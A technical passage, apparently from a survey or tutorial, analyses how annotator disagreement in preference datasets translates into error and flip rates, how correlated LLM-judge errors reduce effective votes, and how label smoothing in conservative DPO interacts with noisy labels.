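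Attempts to raise agreement by selecting annotators had little success. In the summarization study, leaving out the annotators with the lowest agreement didn't help. The InstructGPT team chose its training contractors with a screening test, but members of the separate, unscreened group agreed with each other more often. Collecting three labels per pair and taking the most common choice raised agreement with the researchers to 77%, from 72% for a single annotator on the same pairs.

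### When annotators disagree with themselves

When the same person judges a pair twice, lasting differences in taste between people can't explain a change in the answer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people rejudged pairs of answers to questions from their own chat histories three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times on 51 of 75 pairs, or 68%. The rate was 73.9% for pairs where they had first called one response much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better.

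The 68% rate at which people repeated their choice is lower than most published rates of agreement between two different people, but it isn't directly comparable. The second session offered "about the same" as an option, so the other 32% includes people who moved to a tie as well as those who reversed their choice. The sample is also small, so the margin of error is about 11 points either way, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance.

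People also often fail to notice when their labels have been changed. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose between two AI responses and then explain the choice. In four trials per person, the explanation page presented the rejected response as the chosen one. Participants missed 91% of these 200 swaps, and some praised details found only in the rejected response. The page never showed both responses together, which made the swaps harder to spot. The result is still a reason to check for slips by having annotators relabel a pair from scratch instead of asking them to confirm a recorded choice.

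Ghafouri and colleagues, whose examples of erratic ratings appeared earlier, also asked whether inconsistent annotators choose differently from consistent ones. They used data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The data contain ratings of prompts rather than choices between responses, but each person rated enough prompts to make it possible to study individuals.

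Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy. For annotator $a$ and theme $t$, they define an inconsistency ratio:

$$I_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s ratings within theme } t}{\text{average variance of equally many of } a\text{'s ratings, drawn at random}}$$

The ratio requires at least five rated prompts in the theme. A value near 1 means the annotator's ratings vary about as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts, while a value well below 1 means they vary much less within the theme. Dividing by each annotator's own random baseline keeps those who use the whole scale from looking inconsistent for that reason alone.

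The more consistent half of annotators, those with lower ratios, gave harm ratings that averaged 13.19 points higher than the other half's, and the correlation between a person's ratio and their average rating was −0.65. If inconsistency came only from errors that raise a rating as often as they lower it, the two halves would have the same average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency in these data tends towards leniency. For a training method with a single flip rate, this would mean that mistakes are more common in one direction than in the other and do not cancel.

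Two figures in the paper's abstract overstate how much filtering out inconsistent annotators changes the labels. The abstract reports that filtering shifts mean ratings by over 13 points and changes the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. But the 13 points are the gap between the mean ratings of the more and less consistent halves of the annotators. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only half as much, about 6.6 points.

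Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took their majority vote as the verdict on whether the prompt was harmful, with 50 as the dividing line. Compared with draws from all annotators, the verdict changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when they drew only from the more consistent half, and for 11 (7.3%) when they drew only from the less consistent half. The reported 18.6% is probably the sum of the two, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%, but only the first comparison filters out inconsistent annotators. Some of those 17 verdicts might also have changed if the researchers had dropped half the annotators at random, but they give no figure for that.

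The ratio is also flawed because it makes uniformly strict annotators look consistent. Li and colleagues deliberately wrote prompts at graded levels of harm, from harmless to extreme. A person who gives every prompt about self-harm a 95 has a ratio close to zero on that theme. A person who gives 20 to a question about warning signs and 95 to a request for methods has a much higher ratio, despite having read more carefully. This effect could produce much of the correlation without any carelessness. Random answers could also contribute, because they average 50 on a scale from 0 to 100 and would lower the average of anyone whose considered ratings are higher.

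Better evidence against purely random noise comes from another part of the same paper, which compares ratings of prompts that ask for the same thing in different words. Two such pairs had similar rates of erratic ratings:

| Prompts | Annotators whose ratings differed by more than 30 points | Average rating of each version |
|---|---|---|
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 22.2% | 48.2 and 49.3 |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 24.2% | 79.6 and 64.7 |

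The individual swings cancelled out for the app prompts, as random errors would, but for the reactor prompts the change in wording moved the average of about 90 people by 15 points. The explicit phrase "ignoring alarms" in the first version may have made that request sound worse. One researcher judged which prompts were equivalent, and a reader could argue that the two reactor requests differ in substance. If they are equivalent, collecting more labels on one wording would make the estimate more precise without removing the bias from the wording.

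Ghafouri and colleagues found no separate group of bad annotators whom a developer could remove. The ratios varied smoothly from person to person, and neither demographic nor psychological traits predicted them to any useful degree. The researchers acknowledge that it is unknown whether filtering by consistency improves a trained model.

### Disagreement that reflects real differences

Zhang and colleagues, who traced most disagreement to individual taste, also measured how often annotators' preferences conflict. In MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, annotators preferred opposite responses in 39% of pairs, not counting pairs with only slight preferences. In HelpSteer2, which has three to five annotators per pair, the share was 24%. Quadratically weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

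The share of pairs with at least one dissenter grows with the number of annotators, so a developer can't get an agreement rate by subtracting 39% from 100%. If 90% of people prefer one response, two annotators disagree 18% of the time, but a group of four contains a dissenter 34% of the time. An estimate from the public version of HelpSteer2 would make the annotators look more unanimous than they were, because the dataset's creators had removed the pairs with the most disagreement. Zhang and colleagues had to restore those pairs to get their figures.

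Taking the majority label treats disagreement as error. Zhang and colleagues tested how this affects a reward model. In one model trained on combined HelpSteer2 ratings, the rewards for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points where annotators agreed on a preference, 0.86 where most of them called a tie, and 1.22 where their preferences conflicted. The gap for contested pairs was therefore slightly closer to the gap for clear wins than to the gap for ties. Training Bradley–Terry models on every individual label didn't solve the problem. Contested pairs should have a small difference in reward, but in these experiments the size of the difference distinguished them from agreed pairs no better than guessing.

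Their alternative gives each response a distribution of rewards. The mean represents how much people like the response, and the variance represents how much they differ. The difference between two responses' rewards then also has a distribution, which they divide into bands. Values between −0.5 and 0.5 count as a tie, values up to 1.5 in either direction as a slight preference, and anything beyond as a strong one. Training adjusts the means and variances until the predicted share of people in each band matches the annotators' labels. A pair on which people strongly disagree can then get a wide distribution, while a pair that everyone finds equal gets a narrow one around zero, a difference that a single reward per response would miss.

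This model predicted individual preferences on MultiPref as well as a standard one, with 66.4% accuracy against 66.3%, and was better at spotting contested pairs. Given one contested and one uncontested pair, it ranked the contested one as more divisive 61.5% of the time, compared with 45.8% for the standard model and 50% for guessing. This is a modest success, and training the model requires several labels per pair, which most datasets lack.

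The variance also doesn't show why annotators differ. Ratings of a response can vary widely because annotators often misread it or because their tastes differ. Information about the annotators might help separate these causes, but so far it has explained little. In Li and colleagues' data, demographic and psychological traits accounted for about 2% of the variation in harm ratings, or 7% when the analysis allowed for combinations of traits. Traits could explain only a limited share because most of the variation came from the prompts, which were chosen to provoke disagreement.

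## From an agreement rate to an error rate

Subtracting an agreement rate from 100% to get a noise rate counts every disagreement against both annotators, although only one of them can have picked the worse response. The first version of *ROPO*, from 2024, does roughly this. It reports that annotators agreed on 57% to 76% of pairs of Reddit summaries, using 200 pairs for people and 1,000 for language models, and concludes that about 25% to 45% of labels are noisy. If annotators make independent mistakes at the same rate, these agreement rates imply that 14% to 31% of labels are wrong. The flip rate may be even lower, possibly zero, because careful people also disagree.

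### Where "20–40% noisy" comes from

Gao and colleagues, who ran the noise-injection experiment on summaries and dialogue, write in their abstract that 20% to 40% of the preference pairs used for alignment are noisy. Later papers repeat this range as established fact. A later version of *ROPO* cites Gao and colleagues, among others, for it. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) write that noise exceeds 20% in many datasets, citing the same four papers from which Gao and colleagues took their figures for reward models.

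The evidence is a table of ten rates from earlier work, only one of which describes human annotators. That rate is 19% to 37%, for MT-bench, a set of 80 multi-turn chatbot questions. Gao and colleagues attribute these labels to crowd workers, and they define a noisy preference as one that contradicts the ground truth, such as a domain expert's preference. But the figure comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), in which Zheng, Chiang and colleagues measured how often annotators agreed with each other. Their 58 annotators were mostly graduate students, whom they count as experts. Two annotators gave the same verdict 63% of the time when a tie counted as a third option, and 81% of the time when only votes for a winner counted. Subtracting these figures from 100% gives 37% and 19%.

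Two of the rates for AI labels come from the same paper, one for MT-bench and one for Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous chatbots:

| Labels | Comparison | Agreement, with and without ties | Subtracted from 100% | Noise rate in Gao and colleagues' table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, MT-bench | Person with person | 63%, 81% | 19–37% | 19–37% |
| AI, MT-bench | GPT-4 with person | 66%, 85% | 15–34% | 15–34% |
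| AI, Chatbot Arena | GPT-4 with person | 64%, 87% | 13–36% | 22–36% |

The 22% in the last row doesn't match any of Zheng and colleagues' results. It may be a copying error, since the table also gives 22% for AI labels on summaries. The summary figure and one other come from *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, which compares AI labels with human preferences, so they are probably disagreement rates too. The reward-model figures are presumably the share of held-out human labels that each model failed to predict.

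The upper figure for people, 37%, includes disagreements about ties as well as opposite choices. On the first question of each conversation, Zheng and colleagues compared 721 pairs of human votes, and in 479 of them neither person called a tie. The two people agreed in 81% of those 479, so they chose opposite winners in only about 13% of all 721 comparisons. In another 24%, one person called a tie and the other didn't. A dataset for DPO normally contains no ties, so those disagreements could not appear in it as reversed labels.

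### Dividing the disagreements between two annotators

The derivations from this point on are original working, apart from the results credited to a named source. Suppose that each pair has one correct answer, and that two annotators each miss it on a share $e$ of pairs, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$A = (1-e)^2 + e^2$$

Rearranging gives $2A - 1 = (1-2e)^2$, and therefore

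$$e = \frac{1-\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}.$$

The equation's second solution is above one half, which would mean the annotators do worse than chance. When both labels are equally common, $2A-1$ is kappa.

With 73% agreement, the annotators disagree on 27% of pairs. One of the two labels on each of those pairs is wrong, so these disagreements make 13.5% of all labels wrong. Pairs that both annotators got wrong add another 2.6%, for a total of 16%. The 13.5% doesn't depend on the annotators making errors independently. As long as each pair has a correct answer, the error rate must be at least half the disagreement rate.

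| Agreement rate | Example | Error rate if errors are independent and equally common | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | *ROPO*, lowest | 31% | 43% |
| 70% | *RMB*, helpfulness | 18% | 30% |
| 72.6% | InstructGPT training contractors | 16% | 27% |
| 76% | *ROPO*, highest | 14% | 24% |
| 81% | Zheng and colleagues, ties excluded | 11% | 19% |
| 86% | *RMB*, harmlessness | 8% | 14% |

Subtraction would be right if the second annotator never made a mistake, because every disagreement would then be the first annotator's error. Most references are fallible. If a reference is wrong on a share $r$ of pairs, and its errors are independent of the annotator's, then

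$$A = (1-e)(1-r) + er, \qquad e = \frac{1-A-r}{1-2r}.$$

With $r = 0$, this reduces to $e = 1 - A$. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, annotators agreed with researchers on 77% of pairs. If the researchers made no errors, the annotators' error rate would be 23%. But the researchers agreed with each other on only 73% of pairs, which implies that they were wrong about 16% of the time. The annotators' error rate is then 10%, with a range of 6% to 13% from the margin of error on the researchers' agreement with each other.

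The same correction lowers the figure for GPT-4 on MT-bench. Excluding ties, GPT-4 disagreed with people on 15% of pairs, and people disagreed with each other on 19%. If the people were wrong on 11%, GPT-4 was wrong on about 6%. This estimate covers only the clearer pairs, because Zheng and colleagues counted GPT-4's vote as a tie when swapping the order of the responses changed its answer. The estimate would also be too low if GPT-4 shared some of the people's mistakes.

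A developer who knows nobody's error rate can use three annotators. Each combination of two has its own agreement rate, and for annotators 1, 2 and 3

$$(1-2e_1)^2 = \frac{(2A_{12}-1)(2A_{13}-1)}{2A_{23}-1}.$$

*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, 2014) built on equations of this kind for automatic classifiers. On two real datasets, its estimates came within a few percent of the true accuracy without using any correct answers. *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (2023) disputes its solution for independent errors. One objection is that the square root can be irrational, whereas the share of wrong answers on a finite test must be a fraction. That matters for an exact evaluation but very little for an estimate that already has sampling error, where dependent errors are a bigger problem.

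### A lower bound on the error rate

The formula assumes that an annotator is equally likely to err on every pair. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) calls this the one-coin model, because a single biased coin decides whether each label is correct, and notes that letting the difficulty vary may be more realistic. Preference pairs do vary in difficulty. In an example from *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023), 22 annotators split 11 to 11 over one pair of summaries and were unanimous about another. On MT-bench, GPT-4 agreed with people on about 70% of pairs when the two chatbots were closely matched and on nearly all pairs when one was much stronger.

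Suppose that half the pairs in a dataset are so easy that no annotator gets them wrong, and the other half are so close that every annotator picks at random. Two annotators agree on all the easy pairs and on half of the close ones, so $A = 0.75$ and the formula gives an error rate of 15%. But if each close pair has a correct answer, annotators miss it half the time, and 25% of all labels are wrong.

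The estimate is too low because the mistakes cluster on the same pairs. Both annotators are wrong on 12.5% of pairs, but if each erred independently on 25% of pairs, both would be wrong on only 6.25%. Shared misconceptions also lower the estimate, because annotators who make the same mistake are counted as agreeing.

Let $\varphi$ be the correlation between two annotators' errors across the dataset, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the annotators always err together. Then

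$$A = 1 - 2e(1-e)(1-\varphi).$$

In the example, $\varphi$ is one third. At a fixed agreement rate, a higher $\varphi$ means a higher error rate, so the formula for independent errors gives a lower bound on the error rate as long as the correlation isn't negative. Both labels should also come from the same large pool of annotators. If one label always comes from a far more careful person, the formula can overstate the average of the two error rates.

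One minus the agreement rate is still a useful upper bound on the error rate. Suppose that annotators choose independently given the pair, and that the error rate $e_i$ on each pair is at most one half. Two annotators then disagree on that pair with probability $2e_i(1-e_i)$, which is at least $e_i$. Averaged over the dataset, the disagreement rate is therefore at least as high as the error rate. The two rates are equal in the example with trivial pairs and coin tosses.

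For the InstructGPT contractors, this puts the error rate between 16% and 27%. For *ROPO*, the range is 14% to 24% at its highest agreement rate and 31% to 43% at its lowest, so its figure of 25% to 45% is close to the upper bound at both ends. The upper bound fails if a pair misleads most annotators, who in the extreme case could agree on every pair and always be wrong.

### An upper bound on the flip rate

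An error rate counts honest minority votes as mistakes, so a developer whose training method needs the flip rate has to exclude those votes. In the same example, suppose the coin tosses are close calls on which careful people are evenly split. Annotators still agree on 75% of pairs, but the flip rate is zero because nobody has made a mistake.

The random-flip model separates slips from close calls. Rearranging its formula for $\tilde p$, the chance that a recorded label favours the first response, gives

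$$2\tilde p - 1 = (1-2\varepsilon)(2p^*-1).$$

Two independent labels agree with probability $\tilde p^2 + (1-\tilde p)^2$. Doubling that and subtracting 1 gives $(2\tilde p-1)^2$. If the order of the responses is random, so that both labels are equally common, averaging over all pairs gives

$$\kappa = (1-2\varepsilon)^2 \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[(2p^*-1)^2\big].$$

The average on the right measures how clear-cut the pairs are. It is 1 if careful annotators would be unanimous on every pair and 0 if they would split evenly on all of them. Because it can't exceed 1,

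$$\varepsilon \le \frac{1-\sqrt{\kappa}}{2}.$$

This is the same expression as before, so one number is both a lower bound on the error rate and an upper bound on the flip rate. The InstructGPT contractors' agreement rate of 72.6% corresponds to a kappa of 0.452. If every pair had the same clean preference probability, the flip rate would depend on it as follows:

| Careful annotators who prefer the better-liked response | Average clarity, $\mathbb{E}[(2p^*-1)^2]$ | Implied flip rate |
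|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 16% |
| 95% | 0.81 | 13% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 8% |
| 85% | 0.49 | 2% |
| 83.6% | 0.45 | 0% |

A fairly small change in how divided people are lowers the implied flip rate from 16% to zero, and we can't tell from the agreement rate which row is right. We can still rule out higher flip rates. *ROPO*'s theory defines noise as the chance that a label is reversed, on top of preferences that may already be split. Under that model, two independent annotators with equal flip rates who agree on 76% of pairs can have a flip rate of at most 14%, so 25% is impossible.

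Unlike the lower bound on the error rate, the upper bound assumes that the flip rate is the same for every pair and that annotators slip independently. If annotators never slipped on half the pairs and answered at random on the other half because the responses were too long to read, the average flip rate would be 25%, but the upper bound would still be 15%. Annotators who click the same position without reading also make the upper bound too low, because they raise the agreement rate.

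Liu and colleagues derive a close relative of the formula for checking an annotator against an expert. In their model, the annotator reads a pair carefully with probability $v$ and otherwise picks at random, which amounts to a flip rate of $(1-v)/2$. If a careful annotator prefers the first response with probability $p$, and the expert does so with probability $p_e$, they agree with probability

$$\tfrac12 + 2v\,(p-\tfrac12)(p_e-\tfrac12).$$

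When $p$ is close to one half, the second term almost disappears whatever the value of $v$, so careless work is hard to detect on close comparisons. On three of the four public datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, an expert would need to check between 100 and 500 labels to tell a careful annotator from a careless one with reasonable reliability. That estimate is a best case because it assumes the expert knows the true preference probabilities.

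Liu and colleagues use a reward model to estimate the clarity of the pairs for that calculation. A developer can't use such an estimate to solve for the flip rate if the reward model learned from the same noisy labels. A model that fits those labels perfectly predicts $\tilde p$ instead of $p^*$, so its probabilities already include the flips. The average of $(2\tilde p-1)^2$ then equals $\kappa$, and the calculation returns a flip rate of zero whatever the true rate is.

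Asking the same person twice is more informative, because lasting differences in taste between people then drop out. Liu and colleagues recommend it over expert checks for this reason. Suppose a careful annotator would change their answer with probability $\delta/2$, and slips occur independently at rate $\varepsilon$ each time. The rate at which annotators repeat their choice, $A_{\text{self}}$, then satisfies

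$$2A_{\text{self}} - 1 = (1-2\varepsilon)^2(1-\delta).$$

Suppose annotators agree with each other on 73% of pairs but repeat their own choices on 90%. The upper bound on the flip rate then falls from 16% to 5%. This lower bound is valid only if annotators don't remember their first answers, because a mistake repeated from memory would look like a stable preference.

Zheng and colleagues give a rougher indication of how much disagreement comes from slips. They showed people GPT-4's judgment when it differed from their own choice, and in 34% of these cases people were willing to change their vote. Some had probably noticed a mistake, while others may have found the explanation persuasive. The procedure also missed any slip that matched GPT-4's choice.

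### How many pairs need two labels

An agreement rate from a small sample adds its own uncertainty. If $n$ separate pairs each have two labels, the 95% margin of error on the converted rate is approximately

$$0.98\,\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n\,(2A-1)}}.$$

For $A = 0.73$ and $n = 500$, the estimated error rate is 16%, give or take 3 points. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 4,100 pairs. The margin grows quickly as agreement approaches 50%. With 200 pairs, the number *ROPO* used for people, an agreement rate of 57% would be compatible with error rates from 24% to 47%.

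These calculations assume the pairs are independent. Comparisons taken from the same ranking are not, so 500 of them contain less information than 500 independent comparisons. 500 independent pairs are usually enough, because the choice of assumptions affects the estimates more than sampling error does. At 73% agreement, the error rate could be from 16% to 27% and the flip rate from zero to 16%, depending on the assumptions.

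### Labels from several annotators

The rates so far describe a single annotator's label. A developer who collects three labels per pair and trains on the majority needs the error rate of the majority. If the three annotators err independently at rate $e$, the majority is wrong when at least two of them are:

$$e_{\text{maj}} = 3e^2 - 2e^3$$

An error rate of 16% for single annotators falls to about 7% under majority vote. Using the single-annotator rate for a dataset of majority-vote labels would make the training method allow for more than twice the actual noise. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, some pairs had several labels but most had only one, so the majority-vote rate would be too low for most of the training data.

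The gain from voting depends on why annotators disagree. If half the pairs are trivial and annotators guess at random on the other half, a majority vote of three has the same 25% error rate as a single annotator. Voting can therefore test assumptions about why annotators disagree. In the summarization study, majority labels from three annotators raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. If everyone, including the researchers, erred independently at a constant rate of 17%, agreement should have risen to 78%. If every pair were either trivial or a random guess, it would have stayed at 72%.

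The observed 77% is therefore close to what constant, independent errors predict. It would also fit a dataset where a fifth of the pairs were coin tosses and annotators erred on 13% of the rest, for an overall error rate of 20%. Other mixtures would fit too, and the paper gives no margin of error for the 77%. Still, coin tosses probably don't explain most of the disagreement in that dataset.

Voting also changes the labels on close calls. If 60% of careful annotators prefer one response, a majority vote of three will favor it 65% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels then learns a reward difference of 0.61 instead of 0.41, although nobody's preference has become stronger. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* notes that averaging more labels doesn't remove all the difficulties of an ambiguous task, and suggests designing less ambiguous tasks where possible.

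Some developers keep only the pairs on which two annotators agree. If each annotator independently mislabels 16% of pairs, this keeps 73% of the pairs, and just under 4% of the remaining labels are wrong. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, warn that high overall agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for extracting reliable data in this way. In the example of trivial pairs and coin tosses, 17% of the agreed labels are wrong, because one third of the agreed pairs are coin tosses and half of those have the wrong label. Applying the independent-error calculation to the example's 75% agreement rate would give an estimate of only 3%.

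### Language models that make the same mistakes

Independence is hardest to defend when the annotators are language models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge 1,000 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark in which each pair has a known better response. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.44. Kohli converts this into a number of independent votes with a formula from survey sampling, where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\varphi$ the average correlation:

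$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\varphi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8\times 0.44} \approx 2.0$$

The majority vote of the nine models was right on 92.7% of pairs. In a simulation where the models kept their individual error patterns but voted independently, it was right on 99.5%. The best single model was right on 95.5%, so adding the other eight made the labels less accurate.

Kohli also tested the judges on whether one sentence follows from another. Using models from different developers did little to reduce the correlation between their errors. Pairs from the same developer had an error correlation only 0.05 higher than other pairs, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different developers. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. When all nine gave the same answer, they contradicted the majority of 100 human annotators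 on 9.1% of items, whereas independent judges would have done so on about 0.02%.

Human panels in the same study had 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, against 2.2 to 2.5 for the models, but the comparison favours people. The correct answer was whatever most of the 100 annotators had chosen, so an error made by most of them was never counted as an error, while models that agreed on a different answer were all marked wrong. Kohli also simulated the human panels by drawing ten labels from the pooled votes. The RewardBench result is stronger evidence about the models because its answers are fixed, though it includes no human panel.

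The human figures still give a rough idea of how much varying difficulty matters. On the one task with two options, 4.0 effective votes from ten labels correspond to an error correlation of 0.16. At that correlation, an agreement rate of 73% implies an error rate of 20% instead of 16%.

Most of Kohli's judges are at least a year old, but newer models may not be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that accurate models had more similar errors, even when their developers and architectures differed. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random guesses among the three wrong options. That figure doesn't carry over to preference pairs, where two annotators who are both wrong always choose the same response,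 so the relevant measure is how often they are wrong on the same pairs.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an even higher correlation, averaging 0.77, between the forecasting errors of three models on 568 questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. Errors are more correlated in forecasting because an unexpected event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. RewardBench is much closer to preference labelling. Two models that agree on 90% of pairs would each be wrong on 5% if their errors were independent. With RewardBench's correlation of 0.44, each would be wrong on 10%.

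## Label smoothing and the value it is given

Agreement rates only bound the flip rate and the error rate, but a developer has to enter a single number, and the right one depends on how the training method uses it. Label smoothing is the simplest method that takes such a number. Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's creators, applied it to DPO in a 2023 note, *A Note on DPO with Noisy Preferences and Relationship to IPO*, and the resulting method is called conservative DPO (cDPO).

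Plain DPO trains a model to predict each recorded label with probability 1. cDPO lowers the target to $1-\hat\varepsilon$, where $\hat\varepsilon$ is the assumed rate of wrong labels. Its loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = -(1-\hat\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \hat\varepsilon\,\log\sigma(-m).$$

The first term is the DPO loss for the recorded label, and the second is the loss for the opposite label. With $\hat\varepsilon = 0.1$, their weights are 90% and 10%, respectively.

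### A limit on the margin

Under plain DPO, the strength of the push on a pair is $1-\sigma(m)$. It shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero. Under cDPO, it is

$$(1-\hat\varepsilon) - \sigma(m),$$

which reaches zero when the model's predicted probability equals the target. The margin at that point is

$$m^* = \log\frac{1-\hat\varepsilon}{\hat\varepsilon}.$$

Beyond it the push changes sign, and training brings the two rewards closer together again.

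The margin is $\beta$ times the change in the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities, so $\hat\varepsilon$ and $\beta$ together determine how far the model can move on a pair that has only one label:

| Assumed rate $\hat\varepsilon$ | Margin limit | Change in log-probability gap, $\beta=0.1$ | Change in log-probability gap, $\beta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.9 | 29 | 5.9 |
| 0.10 | 2.2 | 22 | 4.4 |
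| 0.25 | 1.1 | 11 | 2.2 |
| 0.40 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.8 |

Raising $\hat\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.25 halves the permitted change, and so does doubling $\beta$. A developer who raises $\hat\varepsilon$ because the labels look noisy also gets a model that stays closer to its starting point, which could be the reason for any improvement.

The limit matters only if margins get near it during training. At the start every margin is 0, and smoothing with $\hat\varepsilon = 0.1$ only makes each pair's gradient 20% smaller. TRL, Hugging Face's training library, logs the average margin during training. If most margins are still well below 2.2 at the end, the limit has had little effect.

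Smoothing also raises the lowest possible loss on a pair, from 0 under plain DPO to 0.33 with $\hat\varepsilon=0.1$ and 0.56 with $\hat\varepsilon=0.25$. Comparing smoothed losses across settings would therefore favour small values of $\hat\varepsilon$ regardless of label quality. A fair comparison needs a common measure, such as win rate.

### Smoothing does not undo flips

Suppose that 90% of careful annotators prefer one response, so $p^* = 0.9$, and that 20% of labels are flipped at random. The recorded labels favour the better response with probability

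$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74.$$

With many labels on such pairs, plain DPO aims at 0.74. A developer who knows the flip rate and enters it correctly in cDPO gets a target of

$$0.8 \times 0.74 + 0.2 \times 0.26 = 0.64,$$

which is farther from 0.9. In general, if $q$ is the probability that cDPO aims at,

$$2q-1 = (1-2\hat\varepsilon)(1-2\varepsilon)(2p^*-1).$$

Flipping labels at a rate of $\varepsilon$ shrinks the preference by a factor of $1-2\varepsilon$, and label smoothing shrinks it again. rDPO divides by that factor to correct for the flips.

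The table shows the reward differences at which the two losses settle when both $\varepsilon$ and $\hat\varepsilon$ are 0.2.

| Clean preference probability | Reward difference without flips | DPO with flips | cDPO with flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.05 | 0.59 |
| 1.0 | unlimited | 1.39 | 0.75 |

Smoothing shrinks clear preferences proportionally more than close ones, so a lower $\beta$ can't fully compensate for it.

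The same problem appears in individual updates. In the earlier example of a pair with a margin of 0.5, DPO's push was 0.38 for the correct label and 0.62 for the reversed one. cDPO subtracts $\hat\varepsilon$ from both, which leaves 0.28 and 0.52 when $\hat\varepsilon = 0.1$. Both pushes are weaker, but the ratio of the reversed label's push to the correct label's rises from 1.6 to 1.9.

A defender of cDPO could reply that smoothing is meant to limit overfitting, not to recover $p^*$. The figures of 0.74 and 0.64 assume that the model averages over many labels. A model that memorises individual pairs under plain DPO becomes increasingly certain of every recorded label, including the reversed ones. Under cDPO with $\hat\varepsilon=0.2$, it still learns a reversed label but stops at a margin of 1.4 in the wrong direction. On average, smoothing also leaves the better response ahead if $\varepsilon$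 and $\hat\varepsilon$ are both below one half.

This is a good defence of smoothing, but it means $\hat\varepsilon$ need not equal the flip rate. If the purpose is to prevent overfitting, a dataset with no labelling errors may still need smoothing, and the best amount depends on how much information one label gives about a pair.

### The value that minimizes gradient error

Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, derive the amount of smoothing from that idea. Ideally, training would push the model's prediction for each pair towards $p^*$. With only one label per pair, the target is either $1-\hat\varepsilon$ or $\hat\varepsilon$, depending on which response the annotator chose. Without smoothing, the target equals $p^*$ on average but varies a lot from label to label. At $\hat\varepsilon = 0.5$, the target is always 0.5 whichever response the annotator chose,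 which is wrong unless $p^*$ is also 0.5.

The error in the gradient, the direction and size of the weight update, is proportional to the distance between the target used and $p^*$. If labels contain no flips, its expected square is proportional to

$$p^*(1-\hat\varepsilon-p^*)^2 + (1-p^*)(\hat\varepsilon-p^*)^2,$$

which is lowest at

$$\hat\varepsilon = 2p^*(1-p^*).$$

| Clean preference probability | Best smoothing value | Reduction in expected squared error |
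|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 96% |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 64% |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 36% |
| 1.0 | 0 | none |

The best label smoothing value depends on how Huang and colleagues measure error. If they count only how often the gradient is exactly right, the best value is the minority share, the smaller of $p^*$ and $1-p^*$. For $p^*=0.9$, that is 0.1 instead of 0.18.

Under squared error, the best smoothing value for a pair is $2p^*(1-p^*)$, the probability that two careful annotators disagree about it. If a developer has to use one value for all pairs, and contested pairs have gradients of about the same size as others, the best value is the average disagreement rate, $1-A$.

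Subtracting the agreement rate $A$ from 100% can therefore give a sensible smoothing value, even though it estimates the flip rate poorly. For the InstructGPT training contractors, this gives 27%, well above the 16% upper bound on their flip rate, which counts only slips. The quantity $1-A$ measures how often one label fails to predict the next person's choice, whatever the reason.

Flips complicate this. If the aim is still to push towards $p^*$, the best smoothing value for a pair is the chance that its recorded label disagrees with a new, careful annotator. In the example with $p^*=0.9$ and 20% flips, that is

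$$0.74 \times 0.1 + 0.26 \times 0.9 = 0.31.$$

It equals the flip rate only when all careful annotators agree.

The result also applies to one label at a time. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to extend to larger batches, and this limits it severely. When a model learns from many similar pairs, random errors in their labels partly cancel out, but the bias from smoothing does not. If $n$ pairs have the same $p^*$ and push the weights in the same direction, the best value becomes

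$$\hat\varepsilon = \frac{2v}{n(1-4v)+4v}, \qquad v = p^*(1-p^*).$$

For $p^*=0.9$, the best smoothing value falls from 0.18 with one pair to 0.027 with ten and 0.004 with 64. Real pairs push the weights in partly different directions, so the best value for them probably lies between these extremes. A smoothing value of $1-A$ suits a model that treats every pair as unrelated, but is too high for one that learns from what the pairs have in common.

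### Smoothing by the model's confidence

A developer with only one label per pair can't calculate $2p^*(1-p^*)$ for each pair. Huang and colleagues' method, confidence-aware label smoothing, instead groups pairs by how confidently the model predicts a winner and measures how often the recorded labels differ from the model's predictions in each group.

The method divides the range of confidence from 50% to 100% into bands, ignoring which response the model favours. Every band starts with the same smoothing value, $\hat\varepsilon_0$, which counts as though it came from $N_k$ earlier pairs. After each batch, the value for band $k$ becomes

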